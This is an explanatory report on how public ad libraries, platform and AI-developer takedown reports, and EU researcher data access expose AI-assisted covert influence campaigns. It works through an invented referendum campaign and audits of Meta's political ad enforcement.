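# What public ad libraries, takedown reports and researcher data access reveal about AI-enabled influence campaigns

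## What the records are and what a campaign leaves behind

An influence campaign is an organised effort to shift public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run these campaigns, as do commercial firms that sell the service. An embassy that posts its government's opinion under its own name is practising ordinary diplomacy, but if its staff post the same opinion while posing as a retired local teacher, they are running an influence campaign. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company whose fake accounts and pages were active on Facebook and Instagram before and after the 2016 US presidential election.

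Operators now do part of this work with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described five such campaigns in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The operators used its models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, translate text and debug code. All five campaigns mixed AI material with older kinds, such as text written by people and memes copied from the internet.

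Journalists, academics and election officials who want to check for this cannot look inside the companies involved, so they rely on three main kinds of record. An ad library is a public, searchable database of the advertisements a platform has shown. A takedown report is a company's published account of a network of accounts it removed or banned. Researcher data access is an arrangement under which a platform gives researchers data, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The possible contents of each record depend on what traces a campaign leaves and which companies hold them.

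### An invented campaign

Suppose a government wants voters in a nearby EU country to reject a gas terminal in a referendum. It hires a marketing firm, which makes up a residents' group, Harbour Families, to front the opposition.

To make the material, the firm's staff first open accounts with an AI chatbot, ask in their own language for a few hundred comments in the voters' language, and order a logo and a picture of an anxious family on a quay. The AI developer now has the prompts, the answers and the network address of each connection. These records can reveal things that a reader of the finished posts could not see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes users who promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel. They wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told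 it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs (services that mask where a connection comes from), because OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia. One of them ordered logos for a dozen Telegram channels and kept asking for Russian-language summaries of what those channels were doing. Some operators also use the chatbot for internal paperwork, which the developer can then see. *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports that one Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write internal documents about its work for its bosses, and another used it to write marketing materials about itself.

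Once the text leaves the chat window, though, the developer may not know where it goes. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 report that it does not always know how the output of its products is distributed. Operators also use more than one supplier. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers a Russian operation that tried to make its videos with other companies' AI tools, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found a Chinese operation using several models at different stages. If the picture of the family on the quay came from a second company, neither company has the full set of logs, and if the firm ran a model on its own computers, no developer has logs of that use.

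Next the staff set up a Page for Harbour Families (Facebook's public profile for an organisation) and accounts for a few dozen supposed residents who will like and share its posts. Anyone can see the names, pictures, posts and dates. The platform also sees data such as network addresses, language settings and links between accounts. Facebook's investigators used such signals in 2017. Stamos (2017), then the company's chief security officer, reported a search that included ads from accounts with US network addresses and the language set to Russian. It found roughly 2,200 possibly political ads worth about $50,000, and Stamos warned that these did not necessarily break any policy or law. Such a signal justifies further investigation but proves little alone. If investigators conclude that accounts are acting together while misleading people about who runs them, they can classify the activity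 as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the rule that platforms usually cite in takedowns.

Harbour Families also needs a website, which outsiders can partly investigate. The Burke Institute's site, for example, was registered only in February 2025. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Another text on the site, about German politics, mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Svetofor means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call one alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, so the phrase was very likely machine-translated from a Slavic original. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI could directly see only the campaign's social media promotion.

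Then the firm buys advertising. In 2017 an advertiser with a credit card could run ads on Facebook for as little as 50 cents a day, according to *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (Stretch, 2017), the Facebook general counsel's statement to the US Senate. The platform keeps a record of the ad, the audience the buyer chose, the budget and the means of payment. The bank or card company knows whose account the money came from, which outsiders seldom learn without a court or a parliamentary inquiry. Even the payment details the platform sees can mislead. Many of the IRA's ads were paid for in Russian currency, but Stretch called currency alone a weak signal. The sponsor's name, "Harbour Families", is only what somebody typed into a form.

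Finally people see the material. The platform knows which accounts it reached, and the public sees at most some totals, such as views and followers. Here the IRA figures are useful, because they show how small a part of a campaign the paid part can be. Stretch estimated that 11.4 million people in the US saw at least one of the IRA's ads. The ads promoted some 120 Pages, the Pages published more than 80,000 posts, and by Facebook's best estimate about 126 million people may have been served something from them. A complete ad library would have held the ads and not one of those posts. (Being served a post is a weak measure of anything, too: the IRA's output came to about one in 23,000 items in Americans' feeds over the period.)

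### Where the records came from

Ad libraries also exist because of the IRA case. Facebook started looking into ads only after press reports and statements by congressional leaders. In September 2017 Stamos disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and Pages, probably run from Russia, had spent around $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads over two years. Outsiders had little chance of noticing these ads because a targeted online ad appears only to the people the buyer selected, whereas everyone in a town can see a billboard, including the candidate it attacks. *Platform ad archives* (Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues, 2019) treats this invisibility as the main problem that a public archive can correct.

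In October 2017, US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms keep a public record of political ad purchases. Days later, Facebook announced that it would voluntarily build an archive. Leerssen and colleagues think such steps are best understood as an attempt to avoid binding rules, and the timing supports this view. Congress had still not passed the bill two years later.

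Facebook's archive opened on 24 May 2018. In the US, every election or issue ad had to carry a "Paid for by" line, and its archive entry showed the budget and the age, gender and location of the people who saw it (Leathern, 2018, *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*). Facebook promised to keep entries for up to seven years. Google announced its equivalent that August (Smith, 2018, *Introducing a new transparency report for political ads*), and Twitter opened one the same year. The first ads began to drop out of Facebook's archive in May 2025, and those from the 2018 midterm elections have since passed the seven-year limit, so anyone who wants them as a baseline from before generative AI needs a saved copy.

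Takedown reports grew out of the same affair. In April 2018, Stamos (2018) announced in *Authenticity Matters* that Facebook had removed 70 Facebook accounts, 65 Instagram accounts and 138 Pages controlled by the IRA, after months of work. AI developers began publishing such reports later. OpenAI published its first threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), on hackers in February 2024, and a report on five influence campaigns in May. Platform investigators start from accounts and AI developers' investigators start from prompts, so their reports can describe the same campaign quite differently. In both cases, the company chooses what to publish.

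Researcher access has the longest and most uneven history of the three. *Election research in the age of regulated data access* (Darius, Breuer and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the early 2010s, when Facebook and Twitter let outside programs request data through an application programming interface (API). The platforms had built these interfaces for software developers and mostly just tolerated academics' use of them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used personal data harvested from up to 87 million Facebook users, Facebook closed access to user data through its main interface. Twitter, by then X, later shut its API, and Social Science One, a joint project of industry and academia, failed.

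EU law then required platforms to provide researcher access that they had previously offered voluntarily. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, creates two routes (Council of the EU). Under Article 40(12), researchers may obtain public data, meaning data already visible on a platform's interface. Under Article 40(4), only vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project, can request non-public data. Both routes are open only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, and the European Commission (2025) has added detailed rules for the second.

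### What an EU ad library must contain

The DSA also made ad libraries compulsory, though not for everyone. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, explain that the Act works in layers, with some duties for every online intermediary and the heaviest for very large platforms and search engines. The ad library, or repository, belongs to the top layer. Article 39 requires each entry to give:

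- the content of the ad, including the product, service or brand and the subject matter
- the person or organisation on whose behalf it ran
- whoever paid for it, if that was someone else
- the period in which it ran
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups and, if so, the main criteria for including or excluding people
- the total number of people it reached, with a breakdown by EU country for the groups it targeted

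Repositories must also include posts that users have declared to be commercial. The public must be able to search by several criteria at once and query the data by API, according to the text Prighter reprints in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Each entry must stay up while the ad runs and for one year after it was last shown. Platforms need only make "reasonable efforts" to keep the information accurate and complete, and auditors such as the Austrian institute ÖIAT, in *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), have begun to compare how well they do.

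For Harbour Families, the entry might show the picture of the family on the quay, the group's name as sponsor, and that the ad ran for three weeks in spring, targeted adults living near the port and reached 200,000 people. That is much more than anyone outside Facebook could learn about the IRA's ads in 2016. The entry would not include the marketing firm or the government unless somebody declared them, and Article 39 does not require a field for whether AI made the picture.

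Article 39(3) also requires the repository to leave out the content, sponsor and payer of any ad the platform removes as illegal or as a breach of its terms, and to give the grounds for the removal instead. So if the platform takes down Harbour Families' ads, the public entry keeps the dates, targeting and reach but loses the picture and the name. A journalist who had not saved those details would have to hope that a takedown report included them.

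Article 39 covers every ad, whatever its subject, while the older political archives include only ads labelled as political, and the label normally comes from the advertiser. *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, by Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, describes how this worked on Facebook in the US in 2018 and 2019. Advertisers had to pass an identity check and then tick a box for each political ad. Facebook used software to look for ads that met its definition of political but whose sponsors had not ticked the box. When it caught one before launch, it stopped the ad, which never entered the archive. When it caught one that people had already seen, it stopped the ad and archived it with the "Paid for by" line blank. Ads it missed appeared only in Facebook's general library, which then held only ads currently running, so they dropped out of public view as soon as they ended.

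A political archive does have advantages for the ads it includes. Facebook's archive kept ads for seven years, compared with one year under the EU's Article 39. It also gave the amount spent, though only in ranges such as $0 to $100, while Article 39 does not require spending data.

| Trace | Who holds it | Where an outsider might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, drafts, internal paperwork | AI developer | The developer's takedown report, if it publishes the case |
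| Network addresses, language settings, links between accounts | Platform | The platform's takedown report; possibly data for vetted researchers |
| Posts, profiles, follower and view counts | Platform, and the public while they stay online | The platform itself; public data access under the DSA |
| Ad content, declared sponsor and payer, dates, targeting, reach | Platform | Ad library |
| Card or bank account behind the ads | Payment firm; in part the platform | None routinely; sometimes a detail in a takedown report or official inquiry |
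| Website text and registration date | Public | The open web, outside all three records |

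## Four views of how far the records can be trusted

Most of what an outsider could learn about Harbour Families depends on what the marketing firm types into a form or what a company releases afterwards. People who work with the records draw four different conclusions. Some think public disclosure already works and mainly needs better enforcement. The academics and civil-society groups who audit ad libraries think the records contain only what advertisers declare and companies choose to publish, so an empty search proves nothing. Supporters of the DSA's Article 40 think outsiders cannot reliably find coordination without data that the law requires platforms to share. Sceptics think more disclosure achieves little and can do harm.

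Many hold more than one of these views. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, praises disclosure when it describes its own library but sounds sceptical when a law specifies what it must disclose.

### Disclosure works, but needs enforcement

Meta argues from the scale of its ad library and enforcement. In a statement on the US midterms, Meta (2026) described its rules for political ads as "industry-leading transparency" and cited more than 18 million US entries in the library and 200 networks removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour since 2017. Meta requires advertisers to disclose certain uses of AI in political ads, and in June 2026 it said it would add information to ads when it detects that they were made with another company's AI tools.

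Who Targets Me, a British group that monitors political advertising and often criticises Meta, accepts part of this. In *The disappearing ad library* (2025), the group credits the library, along with other policy changes, with deterring "an unknown number" of abuses. The number is unknown because campaigns that never ran can't be counted.

Better evidence comes from outsiders' own discoveries. *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, used Meta's ad library to document a pro-Russian campaign that reached more than 38 million users in four EU countries. Reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched the library for ads featuring 20 prominent European politicians and found AI-edited videos of the Romanian and Italian presidents promoting a supposed diabetes cure. Those ads were scams, but the same search would work on an influence campaign. Meta told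 the reporters that it had removed nearly all the ads they cited at the time they ran, but according to the Bureau's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024), Meta appeared to have acted on fewer than half.

Public data also lets people build tools for others to use. Social Media Lab announced in *PoliDashboard Unveils 25 New Country-Specific Dashboards* (2026) an expansion of a free Toronto Metropolitan University app for exploring political ads on Meta's platforms.

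AI developers add that they can catch a campaign earlier than anyone else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works at what it calls the production stage, before anything reaches social media. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes tracing about 70 fake news sites to one French advertising agency, whose account the company banned before the sites had built a real audience. Developers also get leads from outsiders. Anthropic began investigating a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

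On this view, the failure is in the follow-up. Marc Faddoul, the director of AI Forensics, complained that Meta was not acting effectively "even against operations that have been repeatedly exposed and acknowledged", and said the DSA finally gave the EU the tools to respond.

### The records hold what somebody chose to put there

The AI Forensics study also supports the auditors. Paul Bouchaud, who analysed the ads, told CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, that the only safeguard is still the box that advertisers tick themselves. Meta had failed to identify 95 percent of the political ads he found, so a journalist who trusted the political label would have missed most of them. He could look for them because Meta had expanded its library to comply with the DSA.

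Victor Le Pochat of KU Leuven and Laura Edelson of New York University, who audited Facebook's enforcement worldwide, wrote in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Facebook's disclosure policies were good but "only meaningful if they are enforced". They found that Facebook misclassified 83 percent of cases in which advertisers had not declared an ad. It did especially badly outside the US, and they suspect it had invested too little in handling other languages, though they say they have no inside knowledge. An empty search result is therefore less reliable for a country such as North Macedonia than for the US.

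The auditors could agree with Faddoul that Meta should try harder, but they disagree with him about which ads are missing. In *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2021), Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues point out that domestic parties mostly follow the rules, while foreign actors have less reason to. If the gaps were random, researchers could estimate the missing ads from the visible ones. But if the advertisers with most to hide are the least likely to declare themselves, the visible ads are a poor guide to the rest. Even the entries researchers find may omit important information. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimated what the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under EU sanctions, had bought from Meta by combining thousands of previously detected ads with 480 leaked screenshots from Facebook's ad-buying tool.

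Takedown reports have a similar weakness. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That is a sensible way to choose examples for a warning, but outsiders don't know the total from which the cases came, so they cannot work out how common such campaigns are or what share the company catches.

A platform's policy change can also suddenly alter what an absence of records means. Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta blames the "unworkable requirements" of a new EU regulation on political advertising. Signatories of the *Joint Civil Society Statement on Meta’s Decision to Stop Serving Political Ads* (2025) also thought the regulation had serious weaknesses, but warned that Meta's exit could unbalance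 public debate online. The exit also made the political label useless for finding new EU campaigns, because honest campaigners can no longer declare their ads and dishonest ones never used the label.

### Only compelled access can find coordination

Supporters of legally required access point to the poor record of voluntary access. Alexandra Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on researchers' access to platform data, notes that X ended free access for academics and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers widely used to follow public posts, the following year. Her *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) calls the result a "post-API" environment. Who Targets Me makes the same complaint about ad libraries, arguing that Facebook set the standard itself by moving first, including the seven-year limit, and that most governments then did nothing.

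Coordination between fake accounts used to be easier to spot because the people running them copied and pasted the same text. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has taken much of that advantage away from investigators. If a chatbot can write each Harbour Families supporter a different complaint about the gas terminal, the comments no longer look alike. Shared network addresses and other links between the accounts remain, but the platform holds that data and has little reason to publish it. Article 40(4) gives an approved researcher a right to request it.

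Most of these supporters would not say "only." Boutopoulou's taskforce concluded that no single mechanism would meet researchers' needs. It wants legal protection for scraping (collecting public pages automatically), a better system for people to donate their own data, and an independent body that could obtain non-public data from platforms. She also notes that the EU is struggling to turn a legal right into working access.

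Researchers' right to data also has to be enforced. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers data. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the fine in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) and insisted that the decision concerned transparency and consumer fairness rather than "censorship", a charge that sceptics take seriously.

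### More disclosure buys little, or does harm

The arguments against more disclosure come from several people, some of whom do not oppose it themselves. Daphne Keller and Max Levy, lawyers who have worked for Google and Twitter respectively, give several of these arguments in *Getting Transparency Right* (2022). "We cannot have both optimal research and optimal privacy," they write. Researchers have already identified individuals in viewing data that Netflix released as anonymous. A social media dataset could reveal far more, such as a post about the illness of an uncle who never agreed to appear in the data. Keller and Levy also worry that police could obtain through researchers data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

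They also warn that disclosures could help operators "game the system" by revealing how platforms catch them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese team that used ChatGPT to polish reports on how to anticipate Facebook's enforcement. OpenAI did not trace the team's knowledge to anything a platform had published, so the case shows that the team wanted to anticipate enforcement, but not whether disclosures helped it do so.

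The law professor Eric Goldman objects on free speech grounds. In *Talk Notes on the Constitutionality of Transparency Requirements for Internet Services*, he argues that a rule about what a platform must reveal differs from a nutrition label because it lets the state intrude on editorial decisions. In 2019 a US appeals court struck down a Maryland law on political ad records partly for that reason. The worry applies to both parties. Keller and Levy cite the Texas attorney general, a Republican, who made punitive demands for Twitter's records after it removed Donald Trump. Tech Policy Press' *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* notes that New York and California, both run by Democrats, have passed transparency mandates for categories such as disinformation, much of which is lawful speech in the US.

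The last reason is that the threat may not justify the cost. Companies often grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure from the Brookings Institution. Category One means activity on a single platform that nobody outside the campaign picks up. OpenAI put the Chinese campaigns in Category One, and Anthropic said most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more to engagement than the use of AI. Renée DiResta, who studies such campaigns, accepts that AI can increase their quantity and quality, but in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) she treats whether they change public opinion as an open question.

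That argument was easier to make before October 2026, when OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It rated a Russian campaign in Latin America at 5 and an Iranian one at 4, whereas few earlier cases had risen above 1 or 2, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). The Russian operators had run a think tank and spread fake audio that drew official denials. Sceptics can still point out that the two campaigns succeeded by placing stories in established media, which ad libraries do not cover. OpenAI found that this reached more people than posting from fake accounts, as reported in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). But the public learned about these campaigns from a takedown report, which is a form of disclosure.

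### Where they agree, and six questions on which they part

None of these writers wants to close the libraries. Keller, whose list of drawbacks the sceptics rely on, says in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Some Humility About Transparency* that none of those drawbacks is "a reason to give up on transparency". No writer claims that one record is enough. OpenAI says threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and Keller and Levy would combine public reports, data for vetted researchers and legal protection for scraping. The writers disagree on six questions that evidence can help to answer.

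1. How complete are the ad libraries? People who trust disclosure expect the gaps to shrink when a platform checks ads properly. Auditors expect large gaps, worst in smaller markets and among the advertisers with most to hide. Supporters of compelled access expect coverage to last only where a law requires it. Sceptics reply that even a full library would leave out everything a campaign did not pay to promote.

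2. How do deceptive advertisers hide, and what gives them away? If public disclosure works, researchers should be able to find them from library entries alone. The auditors predict that a leak, a tip or some other outside clue will usually be necessary. Supporters of Article 40 would look to account data. If the sceptics are right, operators should drop each telltale habit soon after somebody publishes it.

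3. Can a record show that AI was used? Meta is betting on advertisers' declarations and its own detection. Auditors predict that honest advertisers will carry the labels and covert ones will not, so that an unlabelled ad could be anything. Article 40 may help less here than elsewhere, since the clearest evidence sits in AI developers' logs and the article covers only very large platforms and search engines. Sceptics doubt that the answer matters much if AI did not make the campaign succeed.

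4. What do takedown reports show, and what do they leave out? The companies' case requires reports detailed enough for others to check and build on. Auditors expect a selection that supports no estimate of how many campaigns exist, and supporters of legal access expect companies to publish less when it stops suiting them. The sceptics need low ratings to remain the rule, which makes the October cases awkward for them.

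5. Can coordination be seen in public data? Anthropic noticed one network when its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, which favours those who think public traces are enough. The Regulatory Review's argument implies that such slips will become rarer. In that case supporters of Article 40 should find networks in platform data that public data misses. For auditors, a failure to find coordination would again prove nothing, and sceptics would ask how many ordinary people's posts the search swept up.

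6. What data can researchers obtain by law? Article 40's supporters predict findings that no voluntary source would have produced, once regulators enforce it. Le Pochat and Edelson also want guaranteed access for journalists, civil society and the public, and would expect a right reserved for approved researchers to leave too much unexamined. Platforms warn of rules they cannot work with, and Meta's withdrawal of political ads from the EU shows that they may drop a service rather than comply. Sceptics expect privacy disputes and court cases, with few discovered campaigns to set against them.

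## How complete are the ad libraries?

An ad can be missing from a library altogether. It can also be in the library without the political label, so a reporter who filters for political ads won't see it. Or it can carry the label but lack a payer, a price or even a picture. Auditors' percentages vary widely, partly because the auditors measured different gaps.

### Facebook's archive in its first year

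Edelson and colleagues first checked whether Facebook's archive was internally consistent. They used Facebook's API to download about 3.7 million US political ads created between May 2018 and June 2019, then compared them with the totals in Facebook's own report on the archive. The report listed 16,160 ads that the API never returned, and the researchers held copies of 7,817 ads that had since disappeared from the archive.

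Bugs caused some of the losses. When the researchers complained, Facebook restored 46,210 ads on which advertisers had spent at least $7.4 million. Other ads disappeared because Facebook applied rule changes retroactively. When it exempted news publishers, for example, it also hid ads they had already run. Advertisers could also dispute the political label. One of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 300 ads that Facebook had withdrawn and agreed that 79 percent did not belong in a political archive, but the rest included ads from candidates' campaigns.

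A much larger failure came after the study period, when an outage made 40 percent of the ads in the library inaccessible. Facebook did not report it publicly, and researchers had to discover it. Somebody who downloads the whole archive every week will notice a loss of that size, but somebody who searches once for a sponsor's name and gets no result can't tell whether the ads are inaccessible or never existed.

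Even the ads that stayed in the archive often had no named payer. Of the pages with at least one archived political ad, 54.6 percent, mostly small advertisers, never named a payer. Ads without a named payer, including those from pages that sometimes named one, made up about 6 percent of spending, or at least $37 million.

Edelson's team could not measure how many political ads were missing from the archive, because the API returned only ads that an advertiser or Facebook had already classified as political.

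### Counting what Facebook missed

Unlike the API, Facebook's website showed every ad a page was currently running, whatever the subject. For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) built software that aimed to visit the listings of 215,030 pages once a day and save the ads before they disappeared. The study covered 71 countries and ran from July 2020 to February 2021, a period that included elections in the US and Brazil.

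The team's conference slides divide the ads into three groups. Advertisers had declared 4.1 million as political. Neither Facebook nor the researchers judged another 29.5 million to be political. Advertisers had not declared the remaining 189,000, but Facebook, the researchers or both judged them to be political. The finding that Facebook got 83 percent wrong applies only to this last group.

To check the ads that Facebook had flagged as political, the researchers labelled a sample of 600 by hand and concluded that 55 percent of the flagged ads in the US did not meet Facebook's own definition. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas that invited people to look at new models. The researchers assumed the same error rate worldwide. To find ads that Facebook had missed, they relied on its rule that candidates, parties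 and similar advertisers had to declare every ad they ran. They counted an undeclared ad from such a page as a miss if Facebook had not flagged it within 14 days.

| | Facebook flagged the ad | Facebook did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | about 29.5 million |

Rounded to shares of the 189,000, Facebook correctly flagged 17 ads in every 100, wrongly flagged 21 and missed 62. Two standard measures follow from this. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, and recall is the share of all true items that get flagged:

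- Precision = 17 / (17 + 21) = about 45 percent
- Recall = 17 / (17 + 62) = about 22 percent

When Facebook classified an undeclared ad as political, it was wrong more than half the time, and it missed nearly four in five of the undeclared political ads that the researchers could identify.

The researchers observed roughly 4.25 million political ads (about 4.1 million + 32,000 + 117,000), including those that advertisers declared. Facebook's archive lacked 117,000 of them, or about 3 percent.

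The 3 percent and 22 percent figures are both true because they are shares of different totals. About 96 percent of the observed political ads entered the archive because the advertiser declared them, not because Facebook detected them. A 3 percent gap may be acceptable to someone adding up what the main US parties spent. The 22 percent matters much more to someone looking for a sponsor who doesn't want to be found, since that sponsor won't declare its ads. Facebook could fairly use a third total, because its 157,000 errors were only about 0.5 percent of the 29.7 million undeclared ads in the data.

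The recall figure could be too low or too high. Facebook's whole system may catch more than 22 percent, because it also stops some undeclared ads before they run, and these never appear in the library. But the figure could be too high because the researchers counted misses only from obviously political pages, about 39 percent of the advertisers in their data, which left out undeclared ads from campaign groups and front organisations.

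The choice of pages matters even more. The researchers took their list from Facebook's own reports, which named every page with at least one ad in the political archive. A page was on the list if it had declared an ad or Facebook had caught one. If Harbour Families, the invented residents' group, never declared an ad and Facebook never caught one, the researchers would never have visited its page, and its ads would not have affected the percentages, however many it ran.

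Nobody knows how many such pages there were. If they had run 100,000 political ads in total, the share missing from the archive would rise from 3 to 5 percent, and recall would fall from 22 to 13 percent. The 3 percent is therefore best read as a lower limit.

The figure is also worldwide, and the rate varied widely between countries. Among clearly political pages, Facebook missed 0.85 percent of ads in the US and as many as 45 percent in Malaysia. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* gives 37 percent for Macedonia and 34 percent for Argentina, with up to a quarter missed in France, Portugal, Serbia and Turkey. These pages belonged to candidates and parties, so their ads should have been easy to identify as political.

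### Missing ads and missing labels in the EU

According to Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Meta's library has archived all ads shown in the EU since 17 August 2023 under the DSA, so an undeclared political ad should still be there, just without the label.

In 2024, the Mozilla Foundation, a US non-profit, and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched the ad libraries for ads they had seen on the platforms. They found 65 percent of the Facebook ads, 85 percent of those from TikTok's main feed, 67 percent of those from Google Search and all of those from YouTube (Deck, 2024, Nieman Lab). Google Search and YouTube share a library, so one library can be complete for one service and missing many ads from another.

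These figures come closest to what an outsider wants to know, because the researchers did not rely on the platform's list of advertisers, but they are still rough. Deck doesn't report how many ads were checked, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The test covered ads of all kinds, and the results for political ads might be better or worse than the average. The figures also describe spring 2024, soon after the legal duty began, and Mozilla and CheckFirst acknowledged that Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn had already improved their libraries.

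In *Beyond the Guidelines*, Bouchaud and Liénard (2024) examined all the ads that Meta had to disclose under the DSA in 16 EU countries. They estimated that Meta moderated only 7.7 percent of undeclared political ads. More than 60 percent of the ads that Meta moderated as political fell outside its own guidelines, so its precision was no better than the earlier audit had found in the US.

Bouchaud and Liénard's 7.7 percent is about a third of the 22 percent that Le Pochat's team measured. One likely reason is that the later study could include every advertiser, even those that had never appeared in a political ad report. If so, Meta catches the pages outside the earlier audit least often. But the studies also cover different years and countries and use different methods, and each depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as political.

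Researchers who work only with labelled ads miss all the political ads that were never labelled. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election*, collected 56,224 ads from Meta's political archive. To remove ads that were there by mistake, they filtered for words such as "government" and "election", which left 47,503. They wrote that "not much can be done" about the ads that nobody had flagged.

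### After Meta and Google banned political ads

The most recent audits were done after Meta stopped taking political ads in the EU, which it did days before the EU's regulation on political advertising took full effect. Google had stopped two weeks earlier, and TikTok had banned political ads worldwide in 2019. Sours (2025), in *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, told developers that nothing would change for Meta's ads outside the EU.

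Researchers can no longer use the political label to find political ads, so they have to search among the commercial ones, and any political ads they find there are ones the platform failed to catch.

Hungary, which held a parliamentary election on 12 April 2026, was the first big test. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Budapest think tank Political Capital, found that most political advertising had stopped. It also examined every ad that the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a group aligned with the government, launched on Facebook between 10 October and early December 2025. NEM ran 76 ads to promote eight AI-generated videos. Meta later removed 47 of them as political, but 18 of those had already been up for at least a week. NEM ran one video in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience, and Meta classified 21 of them as political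 but not the other nine.

By late March 2026 NEM's total had reached 183 ads, of which Meta had classified 84 percent as political, according to Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a briefing for the European Commission from a Berlin-based civil liberties network. That is far above 7.7 percent, but NEM was one of the most closely watched advertisers in the country, and Meta usually acted after people had already seen the ads. Meta seems to have caught a smaller share of the political ads from less notorious advertisers. Another Political Capital review, reported by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, found that 14 of the 106 constituency candidates of the ruling party, Fidesz, ran political ads on Meta in January 2026. Meta caught only a fraction of those ads.

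Candidates are the easiest advertisers to identify, since election authorities publish their names. Le Pochat's team had recommended in 2022 that Facebook treat everything from a candidate's page as political. Four years later in Cyprus, researchers did roughly that from the outside. MedDMO, a Mediterranean research group with EU funding, took the official list of 753 candidates for the May 2026 parliamentary election and searched the platforms' commercial libraries for their names and their parties'. Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports the results:

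| Platform | Political ads found despite the ban | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | at least 2,457 | removed under 1 percent while they were running |
| TikTok | 887, from 67 advertisers and all 15 registered parties | removed one ad in the first 220 days |
| Google | 15, all from one advertiser | not reported |

The counts are minimums. The table omits X because the researchers could not get the data they needed. The search relied on candidate and party names, so it would have missed an ad about a gas terminal that mentioned neither.

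Meta asked advertisers whether an ad was political but did not check whether the advertiser was standing for election, and one candidate went on advertising after 19 violations. Google verified advertisers' identities at the account level, which the researchers thought explained why they found only 15 ads there. This is the best evidence yet for enforcing disclosure more strictly, since stricter verification seems to work. However, Google's public library leaves out ads that breach its ban, and Liberties warns that an absence of reported cases on YouTube "may therefore reflect weak observability rather than low incidence". The low count could mean that Google kept nearly all such advertisers out or that it removed their ads before anyone looked.

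Within 30 hours of the researchers' meeting with Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared. The previous record for a single day was about four. TikTok removed 631 ads within five days of its own meeting with the researchers. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* concludes that direct contact between researchers, platforms and the Commission worked much faster than ordinary reporting. The companies could evidently act on these ads once somebody identified them. Two people each spent about a month on the work, covered by EU grants, university salaries and unpaid time.

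### Gaps that the rules create

Even if a platform enforced its rules perfectly, its ad library would have gaps. The first comes from the definition of "political". *A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google* (Meyer, 2025) gives the definitions that applied to the 2024 European elections. The EU regulation covers any ad by or for a political actor, unless it is purely private or commercial, and any ad "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a legislative process. Meta's definition covers candidates, parties and elections, plus "any social issue" in the place where the ad runs. Google's covers only ads that feature a party, an officeholder, a candidate or certain referendums.

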